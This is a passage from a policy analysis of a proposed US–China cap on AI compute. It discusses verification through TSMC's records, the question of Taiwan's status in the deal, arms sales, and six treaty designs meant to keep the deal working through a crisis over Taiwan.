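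Taiwan's share will probably fall, but slowly. TSMC plans to open a second Arizona factory by the third quarter of 2027, and on 4 December 2026 it announced another $100 billion for the site (Stimson, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investement*, 2026). But Taiwanese rules keep overseas factories at least one generation of technology behind those in Taiwan. Of the 25 factories and packaging plants TSMC is building this year, 13 are in Taiwan (IntelliNews, *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year*, 2026).

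### Why a count at the factory needs Taipei

Under the example bargain, inspectors can confirm that the declared chips exist, but not that the declaration is complete. A count at the factory would let them check for undeclared chips. TSMC knows how many wafers (the silicon discs on which it prints chips) it processes for each customer, how many working chips each wafer yields and how many chips it packages. If its records showed 15.2 million chips for American buyers and Washington declared 15 million, inspectors would know they had 200,000 to find, after allowing for exports and breakages.

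Without the records, outsiders have to estimate how many wafers TSMC makes. Epoch AI does this by dividing TSMC's revenue from each generation of chips by an estimated price per wafer. A 10% error in such an estimate would amount to 1.5 million chips on an American quota of 15 million. The records would also give early notice of new supply, because TSMC makes a processor roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

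Inspectors would need to know who the customers were as well as the totals. In October 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC chip that matched Sophgo's order. American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei.

Beijing would gain more from these records than Washington would. TSMC's records would cover nearly all of the American stock but only the foreign-made part of China's, because Chinese factories make Huawei's current processors. China would therefore rely on a Taiwanese company to find out whether the United States was keeping to its quota. TSMC could hardly share its records without permission from Taipei, which protects advanced chipmaking as a key national technology and decides which foreign inspectors may enter.

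Taiwan's government might not want to help. A cap would limit sales of the island's most valuable export, and AI demand helped its economy grow by nearly 9% last year, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). A loose cap might cost Taiwan little at first, since TSMC cannot meet current demand, but a freeze on new chips would cost it a great deal.

A crisis could also affect the factories directly. China increasingly uses its exercises to rehearse sealing off the island, and in June 2026 its coast guard began patrolling off Taiwan's east coast, according to *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (Wu and Lai, 2026). If the coast guard started stopping cargo ships and aircraft, it could hold up chips, inspectors and China's own licensed purchases, even if nobody in Beijing had decided to suspend the compute deal.

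### Taiwan's status in the deal

Any arrangement with Taipei raises the question of Taiwan's status. The table's judgements about what each government would accept are inferences from how both have behaved elsewhere.

| Taiwan's place in the deal | Beijing | Taipei | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party under its own name | Would refuse, since signing would treat Taiwan as a state | Would like it best | None that includes Beijing |
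| Member as "Chinese Taipei" | Might accept in a body with many members, but hardly in a treaty of three | Would probably accept if it had equal rights | WTO and APEC |
| Company-level arrangement with TSMC | Could probably accept if the text ignored Taiwan's government | Might accept if it gave the permission and could withdraw it | Nuclear inspections in Taiwan |
| Left out | Would accept | Would object, and could keep the records closed | Most deals between Washington and Beijing |

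#### The World Trade Organization

Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules allow any "separate customs territory" that runs its own trade policy to join. Members therefore did not have to decide whether Taiwan was a state. Taiwan applied to the WTO's predecessor in 1990 under the name Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, or Chinese Taipei for short. In 1992 the members accepted that it should not enter before China. It joined on 1 January 2002, three weeks after China.

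A compute treaty could use the same method and admit any territory that controls its own chip production. Beijing would probably want to enter first again, which would be easy if it were a founder. The 12-year wait and the change in cross-strait relations are more worrying. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's yearly assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but Beijing has kept it out since a party less friendly to Beijing took office in Taipei.

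#### APEC and the seventeen rounds

Taiwan joined the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which calls its members "economies", as Chinese Taipei in 1991. Its membership has never lapsed, but its attendance becomes a problem when China hosts. In the Taiwanese opinion column *洪浦釗觀點》中國APEC穿小鞋 台灣會員事實不變*, 洪 (2026) recalls that Beijing rejected Taipei's chosen envoy to the 2001 leaders' meeting in Shanghai, and Taiwan stayed away. A Chinese official delivered the 2014 invitation by hand, while the invitation to the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen came by e-mail.

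Taipei asked for a written guarantee that it would take part in the APEC summit in China on an equal basis. Beijing replied that Taiwan's representatives could attend as normal if they followed the one-China principle and APEC's memorandums, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (2026). Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, stayed home and sent Stan Shih, who founded the computer maker Acer. Both governments found this arrangement acceptable, and each described the terms in its own way.

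That took 17 rounds of consultation, during which Beijing blocked a Taiwanese minister from attending, according to SETN's *新聞幕後／爭平等尊嚴參與！兩岸為APEC磋商17次 認邀請函爭議屬特例* (2026). webindia123's *Taiwan flags improper treatment by China during APEC meetings* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese official still complained afterwards of several instances of improper treatment. Lower-level meetings seem to go more smoothly. Taiwan's labour minister, Hung Sun-han, who attended an APEC meeting in Nanjing that September, told reporters that Taiwan had the same rights there as other members, according to Focus Taiwan's *Labor minister says no 'downgrading' at China APEC meeting* (2026).

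A consultative commission that met every few months could not hold 17 rounds of talks before each meeting. It would work better if its members sent engineers rather than ministers and met outside China. Even then, Beijing could object to a name or a flag at every meeting, so including Taiwan would add a source of disputes along with the data it provided.

#### An arrangement through the company

Nuclear inspections are the best precedent for inspecting AI compute in Taiwan. Taiwan lost its place in the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1971, but the agency still inspects its nuclear material under an agreement with Taipei and Washington. The agency treats its dealings with Taiwan as non-governmental, and Beijing has tolerated them for decades.

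TSMC could open its records to a neutral auditor on similar terms, under a contract instead of a treaty and with Taipei's quiet permission. The nuclear model is not a perfect fit. Beijing has little need to rely on what inspectors find in Taiwan's reactors, but under a compute cap it would rely heavily on TSMC's figures for American buyers, and it might suspect Taipei and Washington of agreeing to understate them. Chinese inspectors would settle that doubt, but Taipei would almost certainly keep them out because they could learn how TSMC makes its chips. The auditor would therefore have to be someone all three governments trusted. This looks the most workable of the four options, though it would give Taipei a veto that no agreement could mention.

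Leaving Taiwan out of the deal would avoid the argument over its status. Nvidia and other American designers know how many chips they ordered, and the US government could pass their figures to China, but China would then be checking American declarations against other American declarations.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the Plan A scenario treats Taiwan and other third parties as "peripheral complications" when they are part of the problem. He says they would bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology, and he thinks the scenario assumes those conflicts away when it calls worldwide participation "surprisingly easy". He adds that individual contributors to Plan A give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and that in their analysis, the chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years is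 about 48%.

The criticism is persuasive against Plan A, which depends on joint control of new chips and could not work without TSMC. It is weaker against the example bargain, because the two governments could start by counting the chips in each other's data centres. However, they would be less able to detect hidden chips, and might later ask for Taipei's help when it could demand more in return.

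### Whether a smaller quota touches a core interest

Even with no Taiwanese records involved, Beijing might see a low quota as an offence in itself. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Xi gave Joe Biden four red lines that the United States must not cross, according to Xinhua's *Xi says U.S. must not cross four red lines* (2024):

1. the Taiwan question;
2. democracy and human rights;
3. China's path and system;
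4. China's right to development.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates the list back to the two presidents' 2022 meeting in Bali. The list mentions Taiwan and the right to development in the same sentence and attaches the same warning to both. The Diplomat (2024) interprets that right here as access to the advanced technology China needs for semiconductors and AI.

China's Ministry of Commerce published the longer Chinese account of the Lima meeting, which is more awkward for a compute deal. In it, Xi says neither country should "deprive the other of the legitimate right to development" to keep its lead. A three-to-one split would keep America's lead by limiting how much compute China may hold, so a Chinese critic of the deal could quote Xi against it.

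Chinese leaders have applied this language to chips for years. According to Beijing, Xi told Biden near San Francisco in 2023 that holding back China's technology was a way of containing the country and denying its people their right to development. In a call the following April, he warned that China would not sit and watch if Washington insisted on doing so. The Foreign Ministry used milder language about the American chip rule of November 2026, calling it "economic coercion."

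All of these complaints concern controls that Washington imposed alone. A quota would differ because China would have agreed to it, received something in return and secured a limit on the United States as well. Xi could present the agreement as an exercise of China's right to development, and few people in Beijing could safely contradict him. But China's consent may not last. In 1922 Japan accepted three tons of large warships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States, partly because both promised not to strengthen their bases in the western Pacific. Many Japanese naval officers came to regard the unequal quota as a humiliation. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and its obligations ended two years later.

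China has long resisted nuclear limits too, arguing that the United States and Russia should first reduce their much larger arsenals. In climate talks it has accepted obligations that leave developing countries more room to grow. Both positions suggest that Beijing would object more to a fixed ratio than to a low starting point. Plan A, in which China's share rises from 8% to 20%, fits these positions better than the example bargain.

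Beijing also says it wants to make AI safe. In Lima, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to keep nuclear weapons under human control, which USIP, an American peace institute, calls the first such statement by China. Two years later, in Shenzhen, Xi asked for cooperation on AI.

These statements are probably sincere, but neither required China to give up any compute. Friedman describes official Chinese policy as combining support for international AI safety with strong commitments to sovereignty, development rights and home-grown technology. A cap would force Beijing to choose between that support and those commitments. If Beijing put safety first, the quota could survive ordinary complaints about development. A Taiwan crisis would still endanger the deal, because opponents could then accuse Washington of crossing two red lines at once.

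### Arms sales as a payment

If Beijing cares most about Taiwan, American negotiators might be tempted to offer concessions on Taiwan in exchange for the smaller quota. Trump came close to suggesting this after his summit with Xi in May 2026, when he told Fox News that a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan was a "very good negotiating chip". The package includes Patriot interceptors and other air defence missiles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump calls $14 billion Taiwan arms deal a 'negotiating chip' with China*. Before the trip, senators from both parties had written to Trump that American support for Taiwan was "not up for negotiation".

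Trump also told reporters that he and Xi had discussed the arms sales "in great detail". Critics objected that this went against the Six Assurances, which Ronald Reagan's administration gave Taipei in 1982. Chatham House's *Trump's approach to Taiwan could jeopardize its future* (2026) describes one of them as a commitment not to consult Beijing on arms for Taiwan. The original wording is a little narrower, stating that Washington had not agreed to such consultations, but Taipei has relied on the broader reading for more than 40 years. When a reporter reminded Trump of the commitment, he replied that the 1980s were "a long way", according to The Next Web's *Trump calls Taiwan arms deal a "negotiating chip"*.

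There is a serious case for offering to end US arms sales to Taiwan in exchange for a deal on AI compute. Arms sales triggered, wholly or partly, eight of the twelve Taiwan disputes since 1992. Ending them would remove the most common trigger for a suspension and give Beijing something it wants more than chips.

In the earlier example with points, Washington lost eight points by ending arms sales, more than the six it gained from the cap. A president who put the loss at only four could offer an end to arms sales in place of chips, tariffs and models, and both governments would gain. But a successor, or a majority in Congress, might put the loss at eight again, and the deal might not last beyond the next election.

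Delivering chips is a one-time concession, but a promise not to sell arms would also require Washington to keep refusing Taiwan's requests for as long as the cap lasted. Washington and Beijing would have to settle whether the promise covered spare parts, training, or missiles that Washington approved years ago. They have argued over a similar promise in the 1982 communiqué ever since they issued it. If the compute deal restricted arms sales, every such argument would become an argument about the deal.

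A clause banning US arms sales to Taiwan would also improve Beijing's legal position. A single arms package could then be a material breach, and Beijing could lawfully shut the inspectors out as enforcement of the deal rather than as punishment over a separate issue.

Beijing might well ask for more after that. Chatham House warns that holding back arms to protect a series of summits could tempt Beijing to seek limits on visits by American cabinet members or stopovers by Taiwan's president. China's threat to cancel the September summit over the package suggests that the temptation is real. Analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) said Washington might keep waiting because two more meetings were due that year. The package was still stalled in mid-November.

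The delay may have less to do with diplomacy than it seems. Taiwan is waiting for almost $30 billion worth of American weapons, and the war in Iran has used up many of the same missiles. Kuo Yu-jen, a defence analyst in Taipei, told Wu and Lai that he thought the problem was that American factories could not make enough, rather than politics. If he is right, Washington could offer Beijing, as a concession, a delay that would have happened anyway, and Beijing could not tell whether Washington had given anything up. If deliveries went ahead once production caught up, Washington would appear to be breaking a promise.

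### Whether dependence on Taiwan's chips prevents a crisis

The concentration of chip factories in Taiwan might make a crisis less likely. Taiwanese officials call it the "silicon shield", meaning that countries which depend on the island's chips have a reason to defend it. In Ketagalan Media, a Taiwan-focused outlet, the lawyer Juan Fernando Herrera Ramos argues that the shield restrains both the US and China. He says both have reason to avoid uncontrolled escalation, because the US cannot replace TSMC soon, and China still needs foreign technology and would suffer badly from the economic shock.

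Sherry Hsiao doubts that chips have much influence on Beijing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, she argues that China wanted Taiwan long before advanced AI existed and would want it without its chip factories. She says the AI race has made Taiwan more important mainly to Washington. Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. Chips would then restrain Beijing less than Washington, because a halt in Taiwanese production would hurt American AI more than a Chinese industry that no longer relied on it.

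Herrera Ramos's argument is stronger for war than for the smaller crises that matter here. TSMC already dominated advanced chipmaking in August 2022, and China still fired missiles over Taiwan and suspended eight channels with the United States. Neither step interrupted Taiwan's chip exports. Shared dependence may even make smaller disputes easier to start, because each government can be fairly sure the other will not let them grow into a war.

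A compute deal would change how much each country depends on Taiwan. If Beijing let its companies buy licensed Nvidia chips, China would become more dependent on TSMC's factories. A tight cap would make the United States less dependent on them by reducing the number of new chips it needed each year. Taiwanese officials who believe in the silicon shield would then have a security reason to oppose the cap, as well as a commercial one.

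## Ways to keep a compute deal working through a crisis

If dependence on Taiwan's chips does little to prevent crises short of war, negotiators would have to write a deal that could survive such a crisis. Suppose a senior American official visits Taipei in the third year of the example bargain. Beijing bars American inspectors and leaves the consultative commission, but says nothing about its quota. The plain bargain has no provision for this. Negotiators could add six provisions. The best evidence on whether they would help comes from an agreement that the American and Soviet navies kept in operation through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

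### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped into one another, and aircraft from both countries made threatening passes. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in 1970. They signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, at the summit that Moscow had refused to cancel over Vietnam. The agreement bars ships and aircraft from simulating attacks on the other side and requires surveillance ships to keep a safe distance, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary. Naval attachés pass on complaints, and delegations meet once a year to review them.

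The agreement came under strain after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that the US Navy accused Soviet forces of eight violations in April 1980, most of them against the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The US Navy's top admiral considered postponing the yearly review, due in Moscow that May. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against postponing because the Soviets might call it a breach and insist on renegotiating, and because the review was the proper place to complain about the Harlan County. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish hospitality, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

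The reviews continued in the early 1980s, when other military contacts had stopped. The main interruption came in 1985, after an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, was killed in East Germany. Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, postponed that year's review from May to November, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Washington had considered staying away in both 1980 and 1985. The two navies were still holding the reviews in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

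Incidents became rarer and less severe after 1972 but did not end. The rules covered only the high seas, and Soviet ships rammed two American warships off Crimea in 1988, according to an Air University book review. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, a Chinese reading of the American records, concludes that the agreement did not reduce tension between the two countries.

#### Why it lasted

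The agreement didn't require either navy to give up a ship or a weapon, so neither had much to gain by leaving. A compute cap would hold China to a third of America's compute for years, so China would have more to gain by suspending it. But demanding limits can also survive a crisis. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to shelve the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, yet both governments broadly observed its limits until the United States exceeded them in late 1986.

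The agreement was also run by naval officers instead of career diplomats, which the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) calls one secret of its success. The officers kept their meetings out of the press, and a Soviet admiral once admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and would be punished. The Soviet navy may also have valued the meetings as a way to compete for money at home, since it was the only Soviet service with a formal American counterpart, according to Redden and Saunders (2012) in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*.

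But low cost and naval management cannot be the whole explanation, because the US–China maritime safety agreement of 1998 has both. It also borrowed many of the 1972 provisions and provides for annual meetings between officers, yet China cancelled its meetings in 2022. The U.S. Naval Institute article suggests that the agreement matters less to Beijing because only the two defence ministries made it, while the 1972 signatories acted for their heads of government. It recommends a new agreement at that higher level. This might help a little, but Chinese leaders determined to make a point about Taiwan could also suspend an agreement signed on their own behalf.

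The difference in motives is more convincing. Redden and Saunders think Moscow signed mainly because it feared that a collision could escalate, possibly to nuclear war. By 1972 Soviet spy ships off American coasts were also as exposed to harassment as American ships near the Soviet Union. In 2012 China saw less danger of escalation and had fewer ships far from home. Redden and Saunders thought this might change in 10 to 15 years as the Chinese navy grew, a period that has now begun. Beijing's fear of what would happen without a compute deal may likewise do more to protect the deal than any clause in it.

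### Whether talking becomes a habit

The AI dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 require about as little of each side as the naval agreement. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They don't limit either country's AI or include verification. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite accusations of AI theft.

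In a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that a strange operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

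Supporters of regular US–China talks hope they will make both governments more likely to talk in an emergency. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". The military maritime talks offer some encouragement, because officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, days after Washington tightened its chip controls, and agreed an agenda for 2027. A Chinese military expert quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) said that such dialogue could reduce miscalculation.

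However, these meetings may continue because the two countries' leaders want them to, rather than out of habit. The Chinese navy said the meetings were meant to implement the consensus of the two heads of state, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). If the talks depend on the leaders' support, the leaders can also end them, as China's did in 2022.

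American calls also went unanswered after the balloon incident of February 2023, despite officials' familiarity with each other. Carla Freeman, of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, explains that Chinese officials avoid talking to Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network might leave only minutes to respond. More meetings between engineers would not give a duty officer permission to speak, but leaders could approve a few replies in advance, such as confirming that a message has arrived and that experts are investigating.

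A few days' silence would do less harm in a dispute over quotas, because each government would probably have months to react. Regular contact helped the US and Soviet navies resolve disputes. John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1983 that when Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a yearly review, the harassment stopped. The US Navy also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after Moscow complained. A compute commission could settle arguments about counting chips in the same way, but only while both sides attended.

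### Six designs

#### A pledge to keep the deal separate

The treaty could forbid either government to suspend inspections, data or payments over a dispute on another subject. Beijing might then keep cooperating under the deal during a Taiwan crisis, even if it suspended cooperation elsewhere. States can also give up countermeasures by treaty, and doing so here would remove Beijing's best legal argument for shutting out inspectors over an arms sale.

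Gorbachev's separation of the INF Treaty from other arms talks was a negotiating decision, so it is weak evidence of how such a pledge would hold up later. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 is a more useful precedent, although India and Pakistan kept it separate from their other disputes more by practice than by explicit pledge. They went on sharing their rivers through wars in 1965 and 1971 and heavy fighting in 1999. The separation failed after decades, in April 2025, when India put the treaty "in abeyance" after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir. The treaty's text does not provide for abeyance.

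A pledge not to suspend the deal over other subjects would also be easy to evade. Beijing could blame a visa problem, or argue that Taiwan is not a separate subject because the island makes most of the chips. A better rule would treat keeping inspectors out for more than two weeks as a breach, whatever the reason.

#### Monitoring without meetings or visits

The deal could survive a ban on inspectors if the cap could be verified for a while without them. The American and Soviet governments verified the SALT limits with satellites and other means of their own, so neither could end verification by refusing visas. Satellites reveal less about data centres than about missile launchers, but sealed cameras, power meters and network monitors could keep sending data after the inspectors left.

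Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections between chips. Engineers might let 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. The group could still be used to answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart also describe secure processors that check what a chip is doing. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. If that work began when the governments signed, the processors might be ready just in time for a crisis in the third year.

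Offline licensing, which Koopmanschap and Barten list among the published proposals, would go further. A chip's built-in software would let it run only with a valid licence, so if Beijing stopped cooperating, the licences would expire and the chips would stop working. Beijing would be very reluctant to let Washington disable computers that China might need in a war. It might accept the method if a neutral body issued the licences, or if only imported American chips needed them.

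China could still unplug the monitoring devices, and nobody could repair a broken one without a visit. The devices also wouldn't find undeclared sites, so the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants US intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute without China's cooperation. It also wants the new AI dialogue to start discussing which verification technologies the two countries would use.

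#### Small instalments

If China received the deal's benefits in monthly instalments, each conditional on that month's verification, it would start losing them almost as soon as it suspended cooperation. Monthly instalments would also limit how much it could collect before suspending. If China were due 600,000 licensed chips a year and received them all in January, it could hold 12% of a five-million-chip quota before shutting out inspectors in February. With monthly deliveries, it would have at most two instalments, or 2%.

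Iran received $4.2 billion of its own frozen money in this way in 2014, in instalments over about six months. Some instalments depended on international inspectors confirming that Iran had diluted enriched uranium. The interim deal held until a fuller one replaced it.

Paying in instalments gives the payer repeated chances to refuse, as happened with North Korea. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for regular shipments of fuel oil and other benefits. The United States and its partners stopped the oil in late 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea expelled the inspectors within weeks. A compute deal could reduce this risk by releasing payments automatically unless inspectors reported a problem, though Congress could still change the law. Large payments seem better at shortening suspensions than preventing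 them, so instalments mainly weaken the premise that an interruption will last too long.

#### A third party for data and funds

The deal could use an inspection body staffed by people from countries such as Switzerland or Singapore. Barring them would be a poor way to punish Washington and would offend governments that had done nothing over Taiwan, so Beijing might choose another target. The body could also hold encrypted declarations from both sides and open them if inspections stopped. If it held money that Washington had paid in advance, Congress would find it harder to cut off a payment during a crisis.

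The United States and Iran made such an arrangement when they settled the Tehran hostage crisis in January 1981. Iran put $1 billion into an account at a Dutch bank and promised to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. A tribunal in The Hague used the money to pay American claimants, and kept paying them while US and Iranian forces fought in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988.

That fund held money and did not need access to buildings. North Korea expelled inspectors from an international agency, so neutral status does not guarantee access. China has also blocked UN monitors in countries friendly to Taiwan, which is a reason to keep the body outside the Security Council's control. Tariff relief cannot be held in an account, but licensed chips could be stored in a warehouse in a third country. A body with many members would also have to decide what to call Taiwan.

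#### A notice period with interim limits

Finke's four-month notice period would help in a crisis over Taiwan only if it covered suspension as well as withdrawal. Under the treaty, the period could begin automatically on the day a government barred inspectors or left the commission. Until it ended, both countries would freeze their number of chips at the last verified count.

The freeze on compute would let the cap withstand a longer interruption, because the response window shrinks mainly as compute grows. SALT II suggests that interim limits can last much longer than four months if both governments find them convenient. But American politicians might treat the last day of notice as the day the deal ends, even if China was about to return, so the text should let both sides extend the freeze a month at a time.

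#### Payment within AI

Washington could leave tariff relief out of the deal and offer China only chips, rented computing, access to models and help with AI safety. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons similarly agree not to build them and gain a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The links would be substantive in Haas's terms, and American officials could more honestly say that compute was separate from the rest of the relationship. This design does the least about Taiwan itself, since it mostly prevents a quarrel over trade from adding to one over Taiwan.

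One advantage of renting computing to China is that Washington could end the rental in a day and China would keep no chips. For the same reason, Beijing might value rented computing less than chips it owned. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House says the best current Chinese model, Kimi K3, was trained on rented computing, using Nvidia chips that its developer accessed through cloud services in Thailand.

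If the US compensated China only with concessions on AI, all of that compensation would also be in the area Congress would probably attack first. Beijing has recently discouraged purchases of American chips, so it might ask for many other benefits before accepting a smaller quota.

### The third-year visit, month by month

Suppose the visit comes soon after the deal's second anniversary and Beijing stays away for 15 months, the length used in the earlier calculations. Gan's catch-up time at two years is 5.7 months, so six months is a reasonable rough limit on how long Washington could wait without information. The entries are inferences about what each design would preserve if it were the only one in the deal.

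| Design | Month 1 | Month 4 | Month 6 | Month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The quotas, on trust | Probably no payments | Washington must trust China or drop its own limit | Little to resume |
| Pledge | A clear breach to protest about | The legal claim | The legal claim | An easier restart, if nobody has withdrawn |
| Monitoring without visits | A view of declared chips | Most of that view | Evidence against a large declared training run | A patchy view, with broken sensors and uncounted new chips |
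| Instalments | All but one payment still to offer | A third of a year's payments withheld | Half a year's withheld | A reason to return, and a dispute over arrears |
| Third party | Neutral inspections, if Beijing allows them, and the fund | The same | The only check on suspected hidden sites | The records needed for a restart |
| Notice and freeze | Both stocks frozen | Protection ends unless both extend it | Nothing, or a renewed freeze | Nothing, or a renewed freeze |
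| Payment within AI | Tariffs stay out of the dispute | Chips under attack in Congress | Perhaps model access | A smaller package to restore |

No design alone gets the deal safely to month 15, and the result depends heavily on what China does with the sensors in the first days. If Beijing expelled the inspectors but left the sensors running, it would have made its protest, and Washington could still see that the declared chips were doing permitted work. If Beijing also switched the sensors off, Washington would have good reason to suspect more than a protest. The plain bargain would not give Washington this way to tell a protest from something more.

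In the better case, with all six designs in place, the third party would record a breach of the pledge during the first month, start the notice period and hold back one instalment. By the fourth month, China would be missing a third of a year's payments, and the two governments would have to decide whether to extend the freeze. An American president who had seen four months of normal sensor data could defend an extension. By the sixth month, the main worry would be hidden sites, which only intelligence agencies or neutral inspectors could look for. After that, the arrangement would gradually weaken. Both countries would have new chips waiting for the commission to count them, and China, with the smaller stock, would probably feel the freeze sooner. That would give Beijing a reason to resume cooperation before month 15.

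In the worse case, the remaining designs would provide about four months, enough for Washington to restart its own research in an orderly way but probably not enough to save the cap.

Nobody knows how much these designs would reduce the risk. If they halved the assumed 5% yearly chance that a crisis over Taiwan would end the deal, the deal's chance of lasting ten years would rise from 36% to about 46%.

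### The leverage each government would give up

Some American officials would object that a protected deal limits their options. The Institute for Progress estimates that tighter controls could raise America's compute advantage over China from tenfold to well over a hundredfold, and it regards a larger lead as leverage in future talks on AI risks. Anyone who shares that view would dislike the three-to-one cap, and would dislike a promise to keep delivering chips during a confrontation over Taiwan even more. The simplest answer is that the deal would bind both governments. Washington would give up punishing China by stopping payments, and in return China could not lawfully shut out the inspectors. That is probably a good trade if Washington values the cap enough to pay for it.

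Beijing would probably object that a promise to keep the compute deal separate from disputes over Taiwan would invite provocation, and this is harder to answer. American politicians would have less reason to avoid visiting Taipei if they knew the deal was safe whatever they did. China has benefited from uncertainty before. Redden and Saunders describe how Chinese ships and aircraft harassed American surveillance missions so that an accident was always possible, the kind of tactic that the strategist Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". Doubt about whether inspectors could stay might deter Americans in a similar way.

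The threat of suspending inspections would deter only people who cared about the deal, however, and Pelosi did not run the programmes that China suspended in 2022. The threat to cancel the September 2026 summit may have achieved more than those suspensions did. Beijing could still use summits, military exercises and sanctions after exempting the inspectors, so it would lose less leverage than the objection implies.

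A narrower promise might satisfy both governments. It could protect the sensors, inspections and payments but leave the commission's political sessions open to boycott, so that Beijing had something visible to cancel. Engineers could keep settling counting disputes in a separate working group, much as the naval officers did. Beijing would also gain something it has reason to want, protection from sudden changes in American chip policy. But a president could promise that protection only as far as Congress allowed, and Beijing would be unlikely to bind itself more firmly than Washington did.
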